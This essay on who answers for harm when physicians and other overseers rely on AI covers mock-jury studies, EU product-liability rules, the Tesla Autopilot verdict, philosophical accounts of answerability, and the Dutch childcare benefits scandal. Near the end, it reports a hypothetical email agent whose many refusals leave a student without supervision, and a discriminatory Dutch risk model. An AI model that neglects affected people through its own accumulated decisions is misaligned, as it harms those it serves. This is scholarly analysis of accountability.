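In the United States, juries decide many of the malpractice cases that go to trial. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how jurors might react to the four combinations in which the patient suffers harm. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 responses, excluding the rest mainly because of failed comprehension checks. The results held when the researchers included everyone.

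Each participant read one version of the ovarian-cancer case. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. It included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

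| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Followed unusual advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected unusual advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All four groups gave the lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice, and US participants gave the highest to the one who followed it. These ratings fit Price and colleagues' analysis, but the ratings for unusual advice do not. By that analysis, a doctor who gives five times the standard dose because an AI wrongly recommended it is likely to be liable, while one who rejects the higher dose is safe from liability. In 2020, participants thought the doctor who gave the higher dose was somewhat more reasonable than the one who rejected it. In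 the later study, none of the three groups rated the two significantly differently.

Tobia and colleagues conclude that people consider both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor followed the AI. These findings may matter less in court than they seem to. If a doctor clearly gave standard care, a judge may end the case before a jury hears it, and most claims settle without a trial. Even so, lawyers negotiating a settlement have to estimate what a jury would do. Unlike the participants in these studies, real jurors would also hear experts from both sides and discuss the case with each other.

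The chemotherapy studies had no version without AI, so they can't show whether using AI raises or lowers a doctor's legal risk. A study led by Michael Bernstein included one. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against a radiologist. In one story the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, missing a chest abnormality delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

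The radiologist missed the brain bleed in every version of the story. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, half did when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. The AI's warning therefore made people judge the radiologist more harshly.

When the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed, the proportion of participants who sided with the patient fell from half to a third if they were told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its "normal" results that are wrong. Bernstein thinks people who aren't given this information tend to imagine that AI gets everything right.

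A jury should also know how often an AI's warnings are false. In the Stockholm screening study, more than nine in ten of the AI's flags led to no cancer diagnosis at the time. A juror who learns only that the AI flagged a woman who turned out to have cancer may think the radiologists were reckless to send her home, but could reasonably change their mind on learning how many other flags the radiologists had to assess. A high rate of false flags doesn't excuse a careless dismissal, but it makes carelessness harder to infer from the outcome.

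In a later study by the same group, nearly 75% of mock jurors found that a radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice, according to Penn State. In that case, the AI had found the abnormality she missed. AJMC (2026) reports that it is unknown whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality. The same radiologist did both readings, so the study doesn't show how jurors would react to a second opinion from a colleague who agreed with her.

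### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails. The front of a car crumples in a crash to absorb some of the force and protect the people inside, whereas a person who absorbs the blame protects the system and the companies behind it.

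One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only them overlooks the role of automation, which had left them with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude and then required them to do so in an emergency.

*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes how the same thing could happen in a clinic. Management buys a system that outperforms doctors, makes the doctors its checkers, and assigns them more patients because checking takes less time than a full assessment. The doctors end up approving almost everything. If the system makes a mistake, the doctor who approved it may bear more of the liability than her part in the decision warrants, which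 would shield the manufacturer and the hospital that designed the workflow. Giorgetti and colleagues call this a "liability sponge", a term they borrow from Elish and Tim Hwang.

Tom Lawton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for AI. They argued that the usual design reduces a doctor to checking the system's recommendation but leaves her legally responsible for decisions she can neither fully understand nor control. Toro-Tobon similarly argues in the BMJ that having clinicians review AI outputs, as US, European and international authorities all recommend, shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and cannot protect patients as promised. The arrangement assumes that people who are already short of time can look after patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software.

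The evidence on overrides supports the claim that doctors are unreliable safeguards. It is less certain that they also bear too much liability. The *Bolam* test protects a radiologist who misses a tumour that other competent radiologists would also have missed with the same tool. Mock jurors in Bernstein's study were, if anything, slightly more lenient when the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist. They were much harsher when the radiologist had disagreed with an AI that was right.

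The danger is greater for the overworked doctors in Giorgetti and colleagues' clinic. Negligence law holds a doctor to the standard of a competent colleague even if she did her best, so a heavy workload may not excuse a careless approval. Managers who set the workload may be more to blame than she is, but her name is on the record, and it is harder to find out who decided how many patients she should see.

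### Choosing the tool and insuring the risk

Doctors have always used tools they didn't build, and they are liable for using them carelessly. One argument for treating AI the same way is that a doctor knows she is responsible for the final decision, can refuse a tool she doesn't trust, and has insurance against mistakes. Making her liable also gives her a reason to check the output and gives the patient an obvious person to sue.

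Patients may welcome clear physician liability. For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians at a Belgian hospital. The patients consistently held physicians responsible for errors, and one said, "There has to be a physician behind it." One radiologist was troubled by being liable for a system they could not modify or audit.

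The argument from choice works well for a doctor who buys a system for her own practice. It is much weaker for Dr Parker, whose hospital chose PE-TER and made its use routine. She can reject a recommendation, but she may not be able to remove the system or find out how its developers tested it.

Insurance partly answers the complaint about unfairness, since an insured doctor rarely pays the damages herself. In the English health service, the hospital trust that employs her normally pays. But insurance doesn't protect her from a disciplinary hearing, a damaged reputation or the distress of having harmed a patient. It also doesn't make the AI system safer. If doctors' insurers pay for errors that the manufacturer could have prevented, the manufacturer has less reason to prevent them, unless the insurers can recover their money or persuade hospitals to stop using the system.

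### Claims against hospitals

A patient can often sue the hospital instead of the doctor. An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, so if Dr Parker is an employee and was negligent, the hospital has to pay. Many US physicians are independent contractors, which makes it harder to hold the hospital liable, but it may still be liable if it presented them to patients as its own staff.

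This route depends on proving that the doctor was at fault. A hospital can also be liable for its own negligence, and such a claim better addresses the worries about crumple zones. US hospitals have a duty to check that the doctors they appoint are competent and to supervise them. A patient could argue by analogy that a hospital should test an AI system before buying it, monitor its results, and give staff enough time to review its outputs. Courts have not settled how far the analogy extends. A hospital that knew its radiologists missed more cancers with a tool than without it, and did nothing, would be an obvious defendant even if no radiologist had been careless.

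### Claims against makers

The EU's revised rules on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, treat software, including AI systems, as a product. They apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product and whether it keeps learning after it is sold. A single wrong recommendation would not normally prove that PE-TER was defective, because every such system makes some errors. The patient would have a better case if the developers had trained the system on very few patients with earlier bleeds and hadn't warned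 hospitals about this.

Patients rarely have the technical evidence to prove such things. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the alleged defect or link is likely. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions.

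The directive also limits what a maker can gain by blaming the person who used the system. If a defect in PE-TER and Dr Parker's careless approval together cause the bleed, the maker's liability to the patient is not reduced. National law may let the maker recover part of the money from the hospital or its insurer, but the patient doesn't have to wait for them to settle their shares. This rule doesn't help a patient if the system wasn't defective, and it doesn't make the hospital liable merely for using the system.

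In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and the AI's output. The Commission has since withdrawn it. The loss may be small for decision-support systems because, as Berz notes, the proposal assumed that ordinary negligence law can handle cases in which a clinician acts on AI advice without special difficulty. Berz disagrees because doctors can't easily check an opaque system for hidden bias. Where it is impractical to prove who was at fault, she suggests that lawmakers consider dividing liability in proportion to each party's contribution or compensating patients without proof of fault.

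### Benavides v. Tesla

A US jury has divided fault between the person overseeing an automated system and the company that made it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone. The car passed a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

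In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67% responsible in August 2025. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com (2026), which drew on a report by Electrek.

Tesla has asked the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit to vacate the verdict, and the appeal was still pending in autumn 2026. The company argues that McGee's recklessness, not any defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). Benavides's estate and Angulo reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot's reputation for safety had misled McGee and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

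*Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports that a trade association told the court it would be wrong to punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that product liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The trade association's argument is strong if a driver ignores clear warnings about a system that works as described, but weaker if the company's own claims gave the driver reason to think he could look away. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $129 million.

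The verdict shows that a maker can share the blame even when the human overseer was obviously careless. It is one jury's decision, though, and does not bind other courts. Makers of medical AI may also have a defence that Tesla lacked. In many US states, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, who is supposed to pass on what the patient needs to know. If courts extend this rule to AI systems, a maker that had clearly warned hospitals about PE-TER's limits could argue that the failure was Dr Parker's, even if the warning was on page 40 of a manual she had never seen.

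## Whether answering for a decision makes someone accountable for harm

Two physicians who discuss a case before treatment can both explain the decision if it turns out badly. Pozzi and colleagues write that answerability of this kind "need not, but can ground accountability". They also describe a clinician's ability to reconstruct her reasons for the patient as a condition that underlies accountability. These remarks suggest that being answerable for a harm is necessary for being accountable for it, but not sufficient.

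### Reasons and sanctions in four combinations

Suppose a surgeon operates on the wrong knee because she skipped the usual check. She tells a disciplinary panel that the day's operations were running late and that she was sure she remembered the scan. The panel decides this is no excuse and suspends her. She is both answerable and accountable, and her reasons helped the panel reach its decision.

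A judge can answer for releasing a defendant on bail without being accountable for a robbery the defendant then commits. She may give careful written reasons, which a higher court can examine, but the victim can't sue her, because the law in England and the United States protects judges from such claims. If her reasons were sound, she doesn't deserve blame for the robbery either.

Conversely, strict liability can hold people accountable for things they cannot explain, because it makes them pay whether or not they were at fault. In England, a council can usually charge a car's owner for illegal parking even if a friend was driving and the owner has no idea why the friend parked there. A manufacturer may likewise have to compensate a patient for a defect that nobody at the company can explain.

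A hospital porter who wheels a patient to the CT scanner plays a small part in the treatment that follows. If the treatment goes wrong, he has no reasons to give for it and faces no sanction. Like the person in Kiener's example who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it, he never had the job of guarding against the harm.

The parking charge shows that answerability isn't necessary for every kind of accountability, but Pozzi and colleagues' condition is more convincing for blame. A council can collect a charge without thinking badly of the owner, whereas a panel that blames a surgeon is judging how she acted, which would be unfair without hearing her. Her explanation may also clear her, for example by directing the panel to a colleague who marked the wrong knee and falsified the record.

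### What reasons need before they support a sanction

A hospital press officer can explain a physician's decision, but nobody would discipline the press officer for it. The person who answers for a decision must normally have made it or contributed to it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that closing a responsibility gap often requires a human who is directly responsible for the particular decision. They think AI systems that give reasons are often the best way to make this possible. A minister who answers to parliament for officials she has never met is an exception, but such exceptions depend on a rule that everyone involved knew beforehand.

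It also matters when the person acquired her reasons. Suppose Dr Parker accepts PE-TER's recommendation after a glance at the screen. The patient bleeds, and that evening Dr Parker finds a good argument that the racing heart made the clot more dangerous. Her argument may show that the full dose was defensible, but it can't show that she chose the dose carefully, because she only thought of the argument afterwards.

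How much this counts against her depends on what she is answering for. A court applying the *Bolam* test asks whether a responsible body of doctors would accept the treatment, so an argument found afterwards may help her. A professional body deciding whether to trust her with future patients has more reason to ask what she was thinking. A dated note is better evidence of that than her memory, but a language model can now write a convincing note in seconds, before or after the decision. The hospital could check whether she opened the record of the earlier bleeding before signing the prescription. Some honest physicians will fail that check because the patient told them about the bleeding, so it shouldn't be conclusive.

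Somebody must also be in a position to judge the reasons. A review committee that can't find out what information PE-TER received can't tell whether Dr Parker should have distrusted it. Even with full information, a committee may lack the authority to judge. Giubilini imagines a doctor who refuses, because of his own moral views, to provide a late abortion to a woman who isn't legally eligible for one, when no other doctor nearby will provide it. Someone who thinks he had a moral duty to help her may well blame him. But if he broke no law or professional rule, a medical board may have no grounds to demand an answer, let alone to punish him.

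Finally, accountability for harm requires either fault or an accepted rule that imposes responsibility without fault. Such a rule is easier to accept if people know about it in advance and can insure themselves or decline the activity. It is also fairer when it requires payment than when it condemns someone. It would make no sense to declare that Dr Parker did nothing wrong and then impose a suspension for the same act.

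### Dr Parker after a bad outcome

If Dr Parker defers to PE-TER and the patient suffers a major bleed, she still made the decision, since she signed the prescription. Her reason at the time was the system's record. A committee can judge whether relying on that record was reasonable for a patient with past bleeding. If the hospital had warned that PE-TER was unreliable for such patients and she ignored the warning, she is to blame. If the record looked equally good for these patients, she has answered truthfully and there is nothing to sanction. The patient may still find her answer unsatisfying, because it is about the system.

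If she overrides PE-TER and the clot grows, she can give a much fuller answer. She can say that she weighed the size of the clot, the kidney disease and the patient's fear of bleeding, and chose to monitor. But a full answer doesn't make her more accountable than the thin one did. Her reasons might clear her completely, or they might expose a fault that a vaguer answer would have hidden, for instance if she admits that she never follows computers. Answerability therefore seems best understood as able to "ground" accountability in the sense that it gives a forum something to judge.

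A second opinion gives the forum more to examine. Suppose a colleague assesses the patient and agrees that monitoring is best. Dr Parker can say that she tested her reasons against his, and that he raised the danger to the heart and she explained why she thought it was small. If he only said "fine by me" in the corridor, his agreement gives the forum very little more to examine.

### Whether the consulted physician is accountable too

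Whether the colleague shares accountability depends on what he did. If hospital policy required his agreement before Dr Parker could go against PE-TER, he helped bring about the decision, and as a physician assessing the patient he had an obligation to guard against this kind of harm. On Kiener's account, this makes him answerable for the harm alongside Dr Parker. If he played the smaller part, though, the patient may reasonably go to Dr Parker first.

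Being blameworthy takes more than being answerable. The colleague is to blame if he was careless, for instance if he didn't look at the scan. But if Dr Parker left the worst symptoms out of her account, he may have a complete excuse while she has none. Two physicians can therefore be answerable for the same harm when only one of them is accountable for it.

If he recommended the full dose and she monitored the patient anyway, he can deny that he contributed to what followed. He might still be at fault if he thought the patient was in serious danger and told nobody else.

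It is less clear whether the colleague is accountable when he agrees with a decision that Dr Parker would have made anyway. Kiener discusses a self-driving car that speeds up because of settings chosen by its user, Dan. A backup system designed by an engineer, Carol, would have caused the same acceleration if Dan's settings hadn't. Kiener holds that only Dan is answerable, because Carol's system played no part in what happened. The colleague could argue that his agreement played no part either. But unlike Carol's system, he was involved, and he could have objected. Dr Parker may be wrong to think that an objection wouldn't have changed her mind, and if nothing he said could have changed it, it's hard to see why she consulted him.

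A consulted physician therefore shares accountability when he has a real say in the decision and uses it badly. Otherwise, he improves the first physician's reasons but does not change her accountability. Hospitals should tell physicians which role they have, since a doctor who thinks he is giving a casual opinion will take less care than one who knows the treatment depends on his agreement.

### Strict answerability and its cost

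Several philosophers have tried to connect giving reasons more closely with accountability. Kiener calls the answerability he defends "strict" because, like strict liability, it doesn't require fault. But a person who is strictly answerable can avoid blame and legal redress by showing that she took due care, which strict liability doesn't allow.

Kiener argues that if a society had a fair and workable practice of answering for harm, it isn't clear why it would also need blame, except where the answers revealed a fault. He challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to explain that need.

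They can object that a company could train its staff to express regret and describe its safety tests after every accident without changing anything. The prospect of a sanction gives the company a reason to make the next accident less likely. Kiener can reply that a company that keeps causing the same harm is at fault, and that its answers would reveal this. This reply holds if someone compares the answers over time and has the power to act on them. Strict answerability therefore needs a forum with some power to act, even though it is meant to work without identifying a culprit.

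Kiener himself points out that when dozens of engineers, testers, managers and users are all answerable, nobody can question them all, but picking out a few is arbitrary and unjust. In a hospital, patients will usually question the physician whose name they know. Starting with the person most responsible would be fairer, but patients can rarely tell who that is. A hospital could help by appointing someone to collect answers from the developers and managers and pass them on to patients.

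### Taking responsibility at will

Kiener (2025) combines strict answerability with the idea that people can take responsibility just by declaring it. A person who promises to help a friend move house creates an obligation that didn't exist before. Similarly, someone involved in developing or using an AI system could say "hold me responsible for this" and thereby owe the victims an explanation, and perhaps an apology and steps to prevent a repetition. The idea is appealing because victims care about being owed an answer, not just receiving one as a favour.

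A person can take on the duty to answer for a harm, but this power has limits. A stranger who claimed responsibility for the bleed would probably insult the patient. Nor can anyone become blameworthy just by saying so. If a military commander used an autonomous weapon with all due care, blaming her is inappropriate even if she says "blame me", and if she was careless, she is to blame whatever she says.

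The main objection is that responsibility can't appear out of nowhere. Kiener replies that the people involved were strictly answerable all along, and that the declaration lets others single out the person who makes it without treating her unfairly. If Dr Parker volunteers to answer for the bleed, the patient no longer has to worry that choosing her was arbitrary.

That deals with the unfairness to Dr Parker better than it deals with the patient's interests. She can't say why the developers trained PE-TER on so few patients with past bleeding. If her offer leads the hospital to treat the matter as settled, the people who could explain this may never have to. And if nobody volunteers, the patient still has to choose among them. A hospital could prevent that by requiring people in certain jobs to accept the duty, but a junior doctor who needs the post is hardly accepting it voluntarily. The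 requirement is fairer for a director who chooses which systems to buy and is paid partly for taking on that duty.

### Overseers of AI agents

AI agents are systems that plan and carry out many steps on their own. An overseer can't approve each step without losing the benefit of using an agent. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe an alternative in which she sets out the agent's purposes and limits before it starts, along with the considerations it should weigh and the situations in which it must consult her. Afterwards she reads its records, compares what it did with what she wanted, and revises the instructions.

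Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Over some weeks the agent declines so many meetings that one student no longer gets any supervision, though no single refusal looked wrong. The student is entitled to ask the head for an answer, even if the head can't reconstruct how the agent weighed each request. The head might justify the refusals by showing that other commitments were more urgent. Or she might offer the excuse that, although her instructions should have treated students differently, she could not reasonably have known they would have this effect. If she can do neither, she may be to blame.

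Baum and colleagues hold that she would be answerable even if her instructions and checks were faultless. Shoemaker would disagree, because he thinks a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened, and nobody can respond to a harm she couldn't foresee. Baum and colleagues borrow Kiener's reply that she had that opportunity earlier, when she took precautions against harms of that type. A precaution against neglecting students is a response to the reasons for not neglecting them, even if she didn't foresee this particular case.

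The reply explains why the head of the group owes more than a bystander does, but it shows less convincingly that she must answer for this harm and not just for her precautions. Shoemaker could accept that she should explain how she wrote the instructions but deny that she must answer for the lost supervision. The difference may be small for the student, since the same conversation would serve both purposes.

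Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could also produce impressive documents without giving anyone real control. An overseer might have a written agenda and a schedule of inspections but no time to read the records. She may also have to work under company policies she didn't write. Making her answer for the result would then be unfair, because she is closest to the agent but other people set the conditions. They respond that the organisation should postpone using the agent in high-risk work if an overseer can't get the instructions and records that make real oversight possible. When the software fails to follow well-written instructions, its provider has to answer for the failure, and a provider and an overseer may both be fully answerable for one harm.

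Baum and colleagues treat the question of who must pay compensation as separate from their proposal, though they think it becomes easier to answer once there are identifiable people to make claims against. They also leave out cases in which several people share the oversight of a system, so their account doesn't settle how two physicians who jointly reject a recommendation should answer for that decision.

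### Sharing responsibility without blame

Lang and colleagues propose "shared responsibilization", in which the people behind a medical AI system voluntarily take responsibility for its errors even though they are not to blame. Clinicians and hospitals would be responsible for explaining the system's recommendations to patients and answering for past harm. Developers and their companies would be responsible for anticipating errors and preventing them from happening again.

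The deferential radiologist, who trusted an AI system's finding that a tumour was benign, would tell the patient that he had relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, and that this had caused grave harm. He would say that the patient's health was his responsibility and add, "I am sorry to have failed in that charge." The hospital might help cover the family's losses, and the developers would use the error to improve the system.

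Lang and colleagues think the radiologist would do wrong by refusing, though nobody could blame him for it. They take this idea from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, who calls such situations "forced supererogation". Normally a person can decline to be a hero without doing wrong, but Cohen thinks that in these cases the only alternative to the heroic act is a wrongful one. Lang and colleagues think the hospital and the developers chose the gap along with the benefits, because they adopted an opaque system knowing that it would sometimes err in ways nobody could explain, and so shouldn't disown it.

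They consider the objection that this puts the radiologist in an unfair double bind. If the system is accurate enough, he arguably ought to defer to it, but he then has to bear the burden of its mistake. They answer that some moral situations are harsh, and that sharing the burden makes it much lighter.

This sharing of responsibility is less equal than it sounds. Developers already have commercial reasons to improve their product, and they can do so without meeting the family. The radiologist has to tell the family in person that he failed. That may not even be true, because Lang and colleagues themselves describe his decision as reasonable. It would be more honest to say, "I decided to trust the system, it was wrong, and I am sorry for what that did to you." Someone from the hospital or the company could be there to explain why they chose or built the system.

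Lawyers may advise the radiologist to say nothing. Lang and colleagues argue that a more accurate system should reduce the total number of errors, and with it the overall risk of being sued, but this does little to help a radiologist already facing an angry family. The Compensation Act 2006 offers more direct help in England by providing that an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence. Even so, admitting a failure is riskier than expressing sorrow.

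Accepting responsibility for explaining an opaque recommendation also doesn't make a clinician any more able to explain it. She can tell the patient why she relied on it and what she didn't know, which may matter a good deal to them, but she still can't say why the system made that recommendation.

### Being vulnerable to those one harms

In *Find the Gap* (2024), Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant say they think the usual worry about control and knowledge is a distraction. Research in cognitive science suggests that people often have limited control over their actions and poor insight into why they act, yet we still hold one another responsible. Vallor and Vierkant prefer the view of philosophers who justify holding people responsible by what it achieves. On this view, when people blame, praise and question each other, they help each other get better at noticing reasons and acting on them.

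For this to work, each person has to be open to being affected by the others. A physician who has hurt a patient can feel the patient's anger, lose a colleague's respect and want to do better. Vallor and Vierkant argue that the real gap is an imbalance of vulnerability: people are exposed to harm from AI and the large organisations around it, but can't affect the system in return. Even if PE-TER explained itself perfectly, it would have nothing to lose from the patient's resentment.

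This helps to explain why a fluent answer from a language model can leave a harmed person dissatisfied, and may also explain why an apology from someone who risks nothing seems to mean little. But vulnerability is not evidence of fault, and the easiest way to restore the balance is to make the nearest person more vulnerable. Dr Parker already feels the patient's anger, while the manager who bought PE-TER may never hear of it. Making Dr Parker more vulnerable would be unfair, and it would teach the wrong person, because she can't retrain the system or change the purchasing policy. On Vallor and Vierkant's own view of what responsibility is for, it makes more sense to make the people who can change something more vulnerable, for instance by having executives meet injured patients or making their pay depend on the system's safety.

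### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to estimate which applications for childcare benefit were likely to contain errors or fraud. For several years, one of its risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Civil servants reviewed the applications with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

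The reviewers could still examine a family's documents, but they couldn't tell whether the model had flagged the family because of a suspicious invoice or a foreign passport. If a mother asked why the authority had picked her out, her reviewer couldn't say. The authority stopped many families' benefits and demanded back everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over mistakes as small as a missing signature. Some families lost their homes. When parents asked for their files in 2019, they received largely blacked-out pages.

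The model was only one cause of this. Human investigators had brought many families under suspicion by targeting the childminding agencies they used, and the rule that a small mistake could cost a family its whole benefit came from the authority's reading of the law. The families could appeal, but the country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019, and later apologised for its part. So for years, a forum with the power to judge these decisions did not protect the families who appealed to it.

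Ministers and senior officials eventually had to answer questions at public hearings of a parliamentary committee, which published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. The whole government resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The Dutch data protection authority later fined it €2.75 million, paid from public funds, for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The state offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each.

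The families suffered serious consequences without being given reasons. The ministers gave reasons years late, and mostly about policies and warnings rather than why a particular family had come under suspicion. The ministers had not decided the individual cases, but resigning over them follows an accepted rule of parliamentary government. Those who had designed or defended the harsh policy may also have been at fault. The resignation was a real sanction, though a mild one for Rutte.

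Kiener's conditions would make the reviewers answerable too, since they contributed to harm they had a duty to guard against. Blaming them for everything would be unfair, because other people had withheld the information they needed. But a reviewer who stopped a family's benefit with no evidence beyond a high score bears some of the responsibility, because she could have asked why the score was high and refused to act until somebody told her. If the authority had required her to write to each family with the reasons for its decision, she would have realised that she had no reasons to give when she tried to write the first letter.
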